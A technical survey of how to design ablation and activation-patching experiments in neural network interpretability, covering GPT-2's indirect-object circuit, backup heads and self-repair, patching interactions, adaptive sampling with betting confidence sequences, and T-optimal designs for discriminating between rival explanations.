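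If the prior variance of m is also ρ², the expected squared error of an unmeasured estimate is 2ρ² without a pilot. After 16 measurements it is 1.06ρ², and after 64 it is 1.02ρ², so further pilot measurements soon stop being worthwhile. In the experiments on Gemma-2-9B, too, a pilot of 16 captured most of the gain, 32 or 64 did slightly better, and 128 brought no consistent improvement.

The same calculation would also have led the researcher to base the correction on the neurons with the largest estimates, which the control experiment shows can nearly double the error. In this model every component is equally informative about m, so a Fisher design does not favor a random pilot over those neurons, and using them appears to save measurements because the researcher wants to measure them anyway. The error grows because the large neurons' errors do not share the common offset. A better model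 could let the error depend on the size of the estimate, but the researcher would have to know the form of that dependence in advance, which a random sample does not require.

The rest of the budget goes to individual components, and its allocation is closer to A-optimality. Expected information gain can't rank these measurements because they have no noise, but a researcher can still rank them by how much error each would remove. If the remaining errors are independent, the best choice is to measure the components with the largest expected errors, and Guided-AP is designed to do this across prompts.

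Zhang and colleagues had no information-gain rule among their baselines. One candidate is a Gaussian process like ShaplEIG's, fitted to the errors instead of the effects. It could learn which components have similar errors and use that to choose measurements, but on a single prompt it would have to beat a method that takes less than three seconds per layer on Gemma-2-9B.

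## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: interactions that single ablations miss

Even an exact measurement of one component's effect can mislead if other components respond to the ablation. The best-documented case is the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers found this circuit by ablating groups of heads as well as single heads, so it is a good test of rankings that rely on single ablations.

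### How the circuit works

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and four colleagues, tested GPT-2 small on sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching. They looked for the heads that act on it directly, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. They arrived at 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

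1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Induction heads detect the same repetition by another route, using information from previous-token heads.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information on, so that later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The other eight heads are backup name movers.

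The circuit's 26 heads kept 87 percent of the logit difference when every other head was ablated. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23 percent of the time.

### Backup heads

The researchers discovered the backups when they ablated all three name movers together. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads were now writing the right name to the output. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation. Only four of these had behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

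*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this change. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Preventing the backups from changing their output lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A ranking by single ablations therefore underestimates both groups, as in the example of two redundant components, but here with eleven heads.

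*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a backup component that does nothing while the main component works can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart only by removing the main component, not by measuring single components more precisely.

The choice of heads to remove also matters. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output distribution and depth in the network. When they removed one of these sets, their method ranked a true backup above another head only about 40 percent of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 94 percent when they removed the name movers. The name movers and the matched sets would score about the same in a design that selects joint ablations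 by how much they disturb the output, even though only removing the name movers exposed the backups.

Even the 26-head circuit leaves out some interactions. Wang's team removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and compared their responses. The responses were similar for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference.

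### Self-repair in other models

Wang's team guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as the general explanation.

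McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. When they ablated layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, and in others, late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the most likely answer lowered its score less. The researchers had wanted to automate ablation studies, but they concluded that choosing components by their total effect would not fully reflect how the intact network works.

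In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the result to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the right answer's score with the drop in that score after the head was ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

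Some of the repair was a side effect of normalization, which rescales activations before the output. Ablating a head often reduces the total activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this, though they treat the number as a rough guide. They also think many rankings can hold up despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when an ablation understates their effects. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified.

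#### Does a backup switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes much apparent self-repair to opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose one component adds 5 to the right answer's score, and a later component, which the paper calls a counterweight, reads that signal and subtracts 60 percent of it, or 3. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5. The smaller drop looks like compensation even though no dormant component has switched on.

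They tested this mainly on four models that judged whether statements were true, changing the signal from one or two key neurons by different amounts. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the cases they checked, normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response. In GPT-2 small, they changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads they examined responded in proportion, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 was by far the strongest.

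Cancellation of this kind also occurs without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, and that the reversal grows when the earlier layer contributes more. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so this reversal can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

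Counterweights may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve information from earlier text and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from components other than the heads' known suppressors. With 20 or more heads ablated, these other components contributed at least twice as much as the suppressors. They could still include unidentified counterweights, so the result doesn't prove that dormant backups switched on.

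### Splitting an effect into two parts

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of why a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda had already distinguished patching a corrupted run from patching a clean one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show exactly how the two results differ.

Their calculation needs four runs. Let Y(i, m) be the output score, where i is the input to the network and m is the input that supplies the component's activation. Each can be clean (1) or corrupted (0). The numbers below are a made-up example.

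| Run | Network input | Component's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) | clean | clean | 5 |
| Y(0, 0) | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |
| Y(0, 1) | corrupted | clean | 3.2 |
| Y(1, 0) | clean | corrupted | 4.2 |

Patching the corrupted run gives the pure effect:

Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 3.2

Patching the clean run, the more common choice, gives a much smaller effect:

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 0.8

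The difference between them is the interaction:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0) = 5 − 3.2 − 4.2 + 0 = −2.4

The effect in a clean run is therefore the pure effect plus the interaction, here 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on information that reaches later layers by other routes. A transformer always has such routes because each layer adds its output to a running total that carries everything before it.

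Name mover 9.9 comes close to this example. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, its average pure effect on the logit difference was 2.575 and its average interaction was −2.281, so patching the clean run gave an average effect of only 0.294.

### When the interaction vanishes

The later layers receive the sum z of the component's output and everything that bypasses it, and they compute a score Ψ(z). Switching from the corrupted input to the clean one changes the component's output by δ_M and the rest of the sum by δ_B.

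If Ψ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum, then changing the component's output by δ_M changes the score by the same amount whatever the rest of the network is doing. Both kinds of patching give the same answer, and the interaction is zero however large the patch. This only has to hold over the range that the four runs span. For smooth functions in general, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

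interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over that range. Zhang and Wang's correction for attribution patching also uses second derivatives, but it multiplies them by the component's own change twice, while here one of the two changes belongs to the rest of the network.

The numbers in the table come from Ψ(z) = 2z − 0.2z², with δ_M = 2, δ_B = 3 and a starting point of zero. The second derivative is −0.4 everywhere, so the interaction is −0.4 × 2 × 3 = −2.4. Halving both changes shrinks the interaction to a quarter, −0.6, while the pure effect only falls from 3.2 to 1.8. The two kinds of patching therefore give closer results when the changes are small.

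#### How much the rankings differ

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each kind of patching and correlated the two rankings. For the indirect-object task, they used two kinds of corrupted prompt. One swaps the two names, and the other replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
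| Indirect objects, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A linear ranking assumes that each component's effect stays the same whatever the other components are doing. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes between closely matched prompts. It is unreliable for larger changes, and the results for GPT-2 medium and XL suggest that the problem can be worse in larger models.

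But when the researcher swaps the two names, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so comparing them shows little about the heads that detect repetition. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 in the clean-run ranking. With three unrelated names instead, one induction head ranks second. The closely matched prompts make the linear approximation better partly by leaving out some of the mechanism the researcher wants to study.

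### The heads that each ranking misses

A rank correlation over all 144 heads gives a lot of weight to heads that hardly matter. But the two rankings also disagree about heads central to the circuit, as these results for three unrelated names show.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Effect in clean run (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
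| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) |

Patching the clean run understates the effects of the name movers and several backups. Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure effect, yet replacing its activation in a clean run improves the logit difference by 0.473. A researcher who looked only at clean runs could conclude that this name mover hurts performance on the task.

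The pure effect misses context-specific heads, which matter only when other heads also receive the right information. An induction head's signal is useful if later heads can use it to exclude "John", but the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to exclude. Only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads ranks in the top 26 by pure effect, while all nine do when the researcher patches clean runs.

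#### Which heads respond to which

The four-run formula measures the interaction between one head and the rest of the network as a whole. To find out which other heads are responsible, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers as a group and measured each backup head's effect again.

Three of the four backups that behave like name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had almost the same effect as before, although all three have negative interactions with the rest of the network. The effects of other backups changed a great deal. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). These two backups also responded most strongly to the name movers in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, which used swapped names instead of unrelated ones.

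Interactions between large groups of heads can be stronger still. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help with the task while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Adding the two separate effects predicts a loss of 6.19 for all the heads, compared with the actual 3.68.

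Two feed-forward layers show the opposite pattern in the Greater-Than task. Their functions overlap, so each matters more when the other is missing. Ablating layer 1 alone reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 alone reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

### Interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interactions, as epidemiologists do, rather than try to eliminate them. One study they cite linked alcohol to a higher risk of a stomach infection in younger people and a lower risk in older ones. An average over all ages would have hidden both results.

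For attention heads, the diagnostic takes little extra computation. In GPT-2 small, patching in the second direction adds only 144 runs per pair of prompts, far fewer than testing every pair of heads. A large interaction indicates that a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, so a researcher could prioritize such heads for joint ablations.

But a head with a small interaction may still need to be tested together with others. Head 11.2 has an interaction of 0.002 with the rest of the network, yet it responds more strongly than any other backup when the name movers are removed. The diagnostic also doesn't identify a head's partners, as the three unresponsive backups show. Finding them still requires joint ablations or a good guess about which heads interact.

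Another option is to evaluate sets of heads directly. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, built sets in Pythia-410M one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. They scored each set out of 2, based on how much of a behavior ablating it removed and how much patching it restored. In the three conditions that needed more than one head, their sets scored 1.41 to 1.83, while sets of the same size chosen by ranking single-head patches scored 1.29 to 1.70. The advantage is modest, and their search optimized the same score used in the comparison.

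Some popular benchmarks would not reveal these problems. Tracr compiles hand-written code into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. The compiled model stores each variable in a separate part of the activation space, and patching one variable rarely changes the effect of another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found no measurable interactions in 99 of them. A method that ranks components well in these models may therefore fail in a trained language model, and testing experimental designs on compiled models would favor linear rankings too much.

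### Large interventions and the linear approximation

Under the linear theory, larger interventions are more informative. In the regression example, setting X to u gave information u²/σ² about the slope β. The FOCUS proof also relies on linearity to show that only the two ends of the permitted range are worth using. But in a network, a larger change is more likely to leave the range where the linear approximation holds.

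A simple model shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose the true response is βu + ½κu² plus noise with variance σ², but the researcher ignores the curvature κ and estimates the slope as y/u. The expected squared error is

σ²/u² + κ²u²/4

The first term is the variance, which Fisher information measures, and it falls as u grows. The second is the squared bias from the curvature, which Fisher information under the linear model leaves out, and it rises with u. Their sum is smallest when u² = 2σ/|κ|.

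For example, with σ = 0.5 and κ = −0.4, the best intervention size is about 1.6, which gives a squared error of 0.20. At u = 4 the variance is tiny, but bias raises the error to 0.66. Averaging over more runs favors smaller interventions because it reduces noise but not bias. With 100 runs, the best size falls to 0.5 and the error to 0.02, while the error at u = 4 is still 0.64.

Large interventions are even harder to justify for ablations. On a fixed prompt, the gradient gives the local slope exactly, and in paired runs the remaining noise comes from differences between prompts. If prompt i has slope βᵢ, a patch of size u changes the score by βᵢu, and dividing by u gives βᵢ for any u. A larger patch therefore adds bias without making the estimate of the average slope more precise.

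A researcher who wants to know what happens when a head is missing, rather than the slope, has to remove the head, even if the change is large. The measurement is correct for that ablation, but the researcher can't assume that half the change would have half the effect, or that the effects of two such ablations add up.

Ahmad and colleagues' experiments suggest a practical limit on the size of a change. They measured each change relative to the difference between two matched prompts. If a neuron has the value 7 on one prompt and 5 on the other, a full swap moves it by 2, while zero ablation moves it by 7, which is 3.5 times as far. In the four larger models, the responses were nearly linear up to a full swap. Lines fitted to three sizes predicted the response at other sizes in this range with a median error of 9 percent of the response range. Beyond a full swap, the responses leveled off.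 In GPT-2 small, four of the ten heads had clearly deviated from the line by twice a full swap, and eight had by four times.

Mean ablation can also move a head's activation outside the range between its values on the two matched prompts. This happened in 8 percent of pairs for name mover 9.9 and in 40 percent for 9.6. It happens mostly when the head's activation hardly differs between the two prompts, because the range is then so narrow that even an ordinary average can lie well outside it. A researcher can check for this from stored activations before running any ablation.

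Even small changes can produce a nonlinear response. The response of the negative name mover 11.10 was curved even within the natural range, because part of the signal reached it through the other negative name mover, 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the two name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear, and its estimated slope almost quadrupled.

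## Certified Interventional Fidelity: choosing ablations adaptively without biasing the result

Researchers rarely choose all their ablations in advance. They run some, look at the results, and run more of whatever looked interesting. A sequential design does this by rule, recomputing the best next experiment after each result. Either way, the finished set of ablations is not a random sample, so a plain average of the results can be badly wrong.

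### How adaptive choices bias an average

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) separates three sources of bias in data from bandit algorithms, such as the one Ghorbani and Zou used to find important filters. A bandit algorithm could also choose among attention heads, with each sample being the effect of ablating one head on a new prompt.

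Stopping when the results look good biases the average upwards. Suppose a patch restores the right answer on half of all prompts, and a researcher tests prompts until the first success. The recorded success rate is 1 if the patch works on the first prompt, 1/2 if it first works on the second, 1/3 if it first works on the third, and so on. On average, the recorded rate is 0.69, although the true rate is 0.5.

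Reporting the component with the largest estimate has a similar effect. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, and each estimate had an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1, the largest estimate would still average about 0.26. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) raises the related concern of cherry-picking in interpretability and suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

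Testing promising components more often biases their averages downwards. A head with unlucky early results gets few further tests, so its average stays too low, whereas a head with lucky early results gets many more, which bring its average back towards the true value. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that this happens under common sampling rules. But Shin and colleagues point out that the proof applies only when the component and sample size are fixed in advance. If a researcher also stops early and picks the component with the highest average, the net bias can be upward or downward.

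Another problem arises when the claim is about an average over many ablations. Suppose a simplified explanation of a network wrongly predicts the output for 2 percent of ablations in early layers and 40 percent in late layers, and 90 percent of the ablations covered by the claim are in early layers. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 5.8 percent. A researcher who notices the failures and does 55 percent of the runs in late layers would record a failure rate of 22.9 percent, even if every measurement were correct, because late layers make up a larger share of the runs than of the ablations covered by the claim.

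### Keeping the claim fixed

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, lets a researcher choose ablations adaptively and still estimate the original average. It has four steps:

1. State the claim as the average of a score between 0 and 1, over a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions.
2. Draw each intervention from the mixture q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃, where q̃ is an adaptive proposal that may depend on all earlier results.
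3. Multiply each score by the weight w = Π(I)/q(I), where I is the intervention drawn.
4. Report the average of the weighted scores with a confidence interval that allows for repeated checking.

If the mixture draws an intervention three times as often as Π would, each result from it counts a third as much. This weighting keeps the average unbiased for any proposal, as long as the researcher chooses the proposal before seeing the current result.

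If α is 0.5 in the example and the adaptive half of the draws all go to late layers, late layers get 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the runs, with a weight of 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Early layers get 0.45 of the runs, with a weight of 2. The weighted failure rate is 0.45 × 2 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.40, which is again 5.8 percent.

The random part of the mixture keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). Without it, an intervention that the proposal almost never picks would get a very large weight when picked. The alternative is to cap large weights, but *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that the estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased unless the researcher corrects for the cap. Asiaee's weights account only for the choice of intervention, so the inputs must still be drawn at random from D. A researcher who also picks the prompts adaptively would need to include that choice in the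 weights.

Adaptive sampling can make the estimate more precise. A single score in the example has a variance of 0.055 under random sampling and 0.040 under the mixture. The best design would put a third of the runs in late layers, which would lower the variance to 0.033. Finding that share requires knowing roughly where the failures are, and any nonlinear design has the same difficulty.

### Intervals that allow repeated checking

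For n scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval with half-width

√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the permitted probability of error. A half-width of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence therefore takes log(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 runs.

This holds only if the researcher chose n in advance, not if they check after every run and stop at a favorable moment. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that with probability 1 − δ all contain the true value. Asiaee's simplest version divides the error probability among the runs as FOCUS's stopping rule does. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 then takes 4,172 runs.

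Adaptive sampling widens these bounds further, because a weighted score can be as large as 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the half-width doubles. The half-width shrinks only with the square root of n, so for the same precision the fixed-sample bound requires 2,952 runs instead of 738, and the confidence sequence requires about 19,100. The bounds widen even in the example with early and late layers, where the mixture lowered the variance.

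Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the scores. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that the bound assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, although a score that equals 1 in 99 percent of runs has a variance of only about 0.01. Asiaee therefore also uses a method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that adapts to the observed variance.

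This method treats each possible mean m as a betting game. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every run that the score Y will be above or below m. After n runs the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where the gambler sets each stake λ before seeing the result. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the capital has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For 95 percent confidence, the researcher can rule out m once the capital reaches 20. The values not yet ruled out form the confidence interval.

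Suppose a researcher compares a network with itself, so that the disagreement score is always 0, and wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 5 percent. At the largest stake Asiaee allows, −1/2, each run multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, so the capital reaches 20 after 122 runs. In Asiaee's experiment, this comparison took 125 runs, compared with 4,172 using the Hoeffding sequence.

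Asiaee divides weighted scores by the largest possible weight before betting and rescales the interval afterwards. The approach builds on *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes a version that doesn't require knowing the largest weight.

A researcher who can commit to a sample size has less need for confidence sequences. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) found that they were often wider than intervals based on a normal approximation, which are valid only at the planned size. Neither corrects for picking the best of many components. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of components. For 144 heads, this raises the fixed-sample requirement from 738 to 1,732 runs per head.

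### Results on MNIST and GPT-2

Asiaee trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST and made smaller versions that kept only some of the second layer's units. Each test compared the original network with a smaller version. It picked a random subset of the kept units, a tenth of them on average, and replaced their values in both networks with the values they took on another image. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the two networks gave the same answer.

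Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by copying the heads' activations from clean prompts into runs on corrupted prompts. The score is the share of the logit difference that this patching recovers, clipped to between 0 and 1. The table shows how many runs it took to establish each claim with 95 percent confidence.

| Claim | Estimate | Runs, Hoeffding | Runs, betting |
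|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most variable MNIST units, fidelity at least 0.90 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| 256 most variable MNIST units, fidelity at least 0.95 | 0.990 | 6,888 | 252 |
| 256 MNIST units after merging by learned maps, fidelity at least 0.95 | 0.984 | 9,849 | 342 |
| 13 GPT-2 heads, recovery at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |
| 13 GPT-2 heads, recovery at least 0.95 | 0.972 | over 2,000 | 357 |
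| 3 GPT-2 name movers, recovery at least 0.90 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 |

Betting typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than Hoeffding. It can also detect differences that Hoeffding misses. When Asiaee tested two of the smaller MNIST networks on the same images and interventions, their disagreement rates differed by 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with Hoeffding and 0.016 with betting, so only betting showed a real difference.

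The guarantee held under repeated checking. In 500 trials, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95 percent betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6 percent of trials, and the Hoeffding intervals contained it in every trial.

A certified claim applies only to the stated interventions. When Asiaee overwrote half of the kept units instead of a tenth, the fidelity of the network with the 256 most variable units fell from 0.990 to 0.689.

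A high score also doesn't mean that the explanation is complete. The three name movers recovered 96 percent of the logit difference by themselves, but their clean activations already contain what the earlier heads computed. A precise average can't reveal those earlier steps. It also doesn't show whether a search on other data would find the same circuit. To check this, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

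#### Adaptive against random sampling

The GPT-2 experiments used only random sampling. On MNIST, Asiaee compared random sampling with two adaptive proposals, both with α = 0.3 and betting intervals. One always favored units with large outgoing weights. The other favored units involved in earlier failures and was updated every 100 runs. The table gives the median number of runs over five repetitions.

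| Task | Random | Earlier failures | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that fidelity is below 0.70 (estimate about 0.55) | 88 | 118 | 201 |
| Show that fidelity is at least 0.90 (estimate about 0.92) | 1,217 | 3,800 | 1,708 |

Random sampling had the lowest median on both tasks. The two methods were close on the first task, where the proposal based on earlier failures was faster in three of the five repetitions. Asiaee concludes that adaptive proposals are more useful for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity.

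The first task was a weak test of that idea, since about 45 percent of random interventions produced a failure. Adaptive sampling should help most when failures are rare and the proposal can predict where they are. If it predicts poorly, the weights only add noise. In another test, certifying a fidelity of 0.95 took a median of 223 runs with α = 0 and 575 with α = 0.7. Values of 0.1 and 0.2 gave slightly lower medians than random sampling, but each setting was repeated only three times, so the difference could be chance.

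### Choosing the ablation on which explanations disagree

A researcher may have two rival explanations of a behavior and want to know which is right. Statisticians have a design criterion for this, T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, define it as follows. Assume that one model, η, is true, and let the rival η₂ have adjustable parameters θ₂. If ξ(x) is the share of runs given to experiment x, the best design maximizes

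Δ(ξ) = min over θ₂ of Σₓ ξ(x) (η(x) − η₂(x, θ₂))²

The criterion takes a minimum because a supporter of the rival model could refit it to the new data, so the design has to produce a disagreement that refitting cannot remove. Dette and Titoff prove that when the rival is refitted to minimize its largest error, a T-optimal design uses only the experiments where that largest error occurs.

In the earlier example with two redundant components, the output is 1 unless both A and B are off. The rival explanation is that their effects add. An additive model fits any three of the four runs exactly, so Δ is zero for all the three-run designs, which were equally good under D-optimality. The T-optimal design gives each run a quarter of the budget. The best additive model then predicts 1.25 with both components on, 0.75 with either one off and 0.25 with both off, an error of 0.25 on each run.

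If the rival explanation is that neither component matters and the output is always 1, there is nothing to refit. The whole budget then goes to the double ablation, the only run for which the two explanations predict different outputs.

A T-optimal design, like other locally optimal designs, depends on a guess about the true model, and *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) notes that it can be very sensitive to wrong parameters in that guess. Dette and Titoff show that T-optimal designs often include too few different experiments to estimate every parameter of the larger model, so a researcher who has identified the right explanation may need more runs to measure its effects.

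#### A test on image classifiers

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on neural networks. The method starts with all the candidate explanations that fit the existing data and finds the lowest-cost intervention on which at least two of them predict different outputs. It runs that intervention on the network, discards the candidates that were wrong, and repeats until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention. T-optimality instead chooses the intervention that maximizes the disagreement.

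Each network took three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determined which of the other two to classify, and the network output whether that one was 5 or more. In the ordinary images, digits of 5 or more were reddish and smaller ones greenish, so using color worked as well as using shape. Three networks trained only on such images scored 100 percent by using color. The interventions recolored digits or swapped them for others. Some tests also overwrote the internal unit that represents the first digit, as activation patching does.

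In a simpler version with two colors, the network could read each digit in four ways, which gives 4³ = 64 candidates. Identifying one of 64 equally likely candidates takes six bits, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one. With up to two image changes per intervention, the method never needed more than six interventions. Choosing interventions by expected information per unit of cost did equally well. Although the network has no noise, information gain can still rank interventions because we don't know which candidate is right.

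With continuous colors, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, at a total cost of 4.0. The total cost rose to 5.3 with random choices among interventions on which some candidates disagreed, and to 33.9 with random choices among all permitted interventions. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping interventions on which every candidate agreed. The final predictions were correct in all 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates.

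The method failed when every candidate contained the same error. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks whose output ignored the internal unit for the first digit and used a separate route instead, but in every candidate the output depended on that unit. With interventions on that unit and a larger budget, 97 percent of runs ended with the candidates giving the same predictions, which were wrong for some interventions. The method never tested whether the unit mattered because the candidates did not differ on that point.

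Twenty random interventions afterwards exposed 69 percent of these errors. Choosing interventions at random from the start exposed the problem in 97 percent of runs, but took about three times as much computation. If an explanation is wrong about 5 percent of the permitted interventions, about 60 random checks will find a mistake with 95 percent probability. The random draws in Asiaee's mixture could serve as these checks. With α = 0.5, about 120 runs would include 60 random draws.
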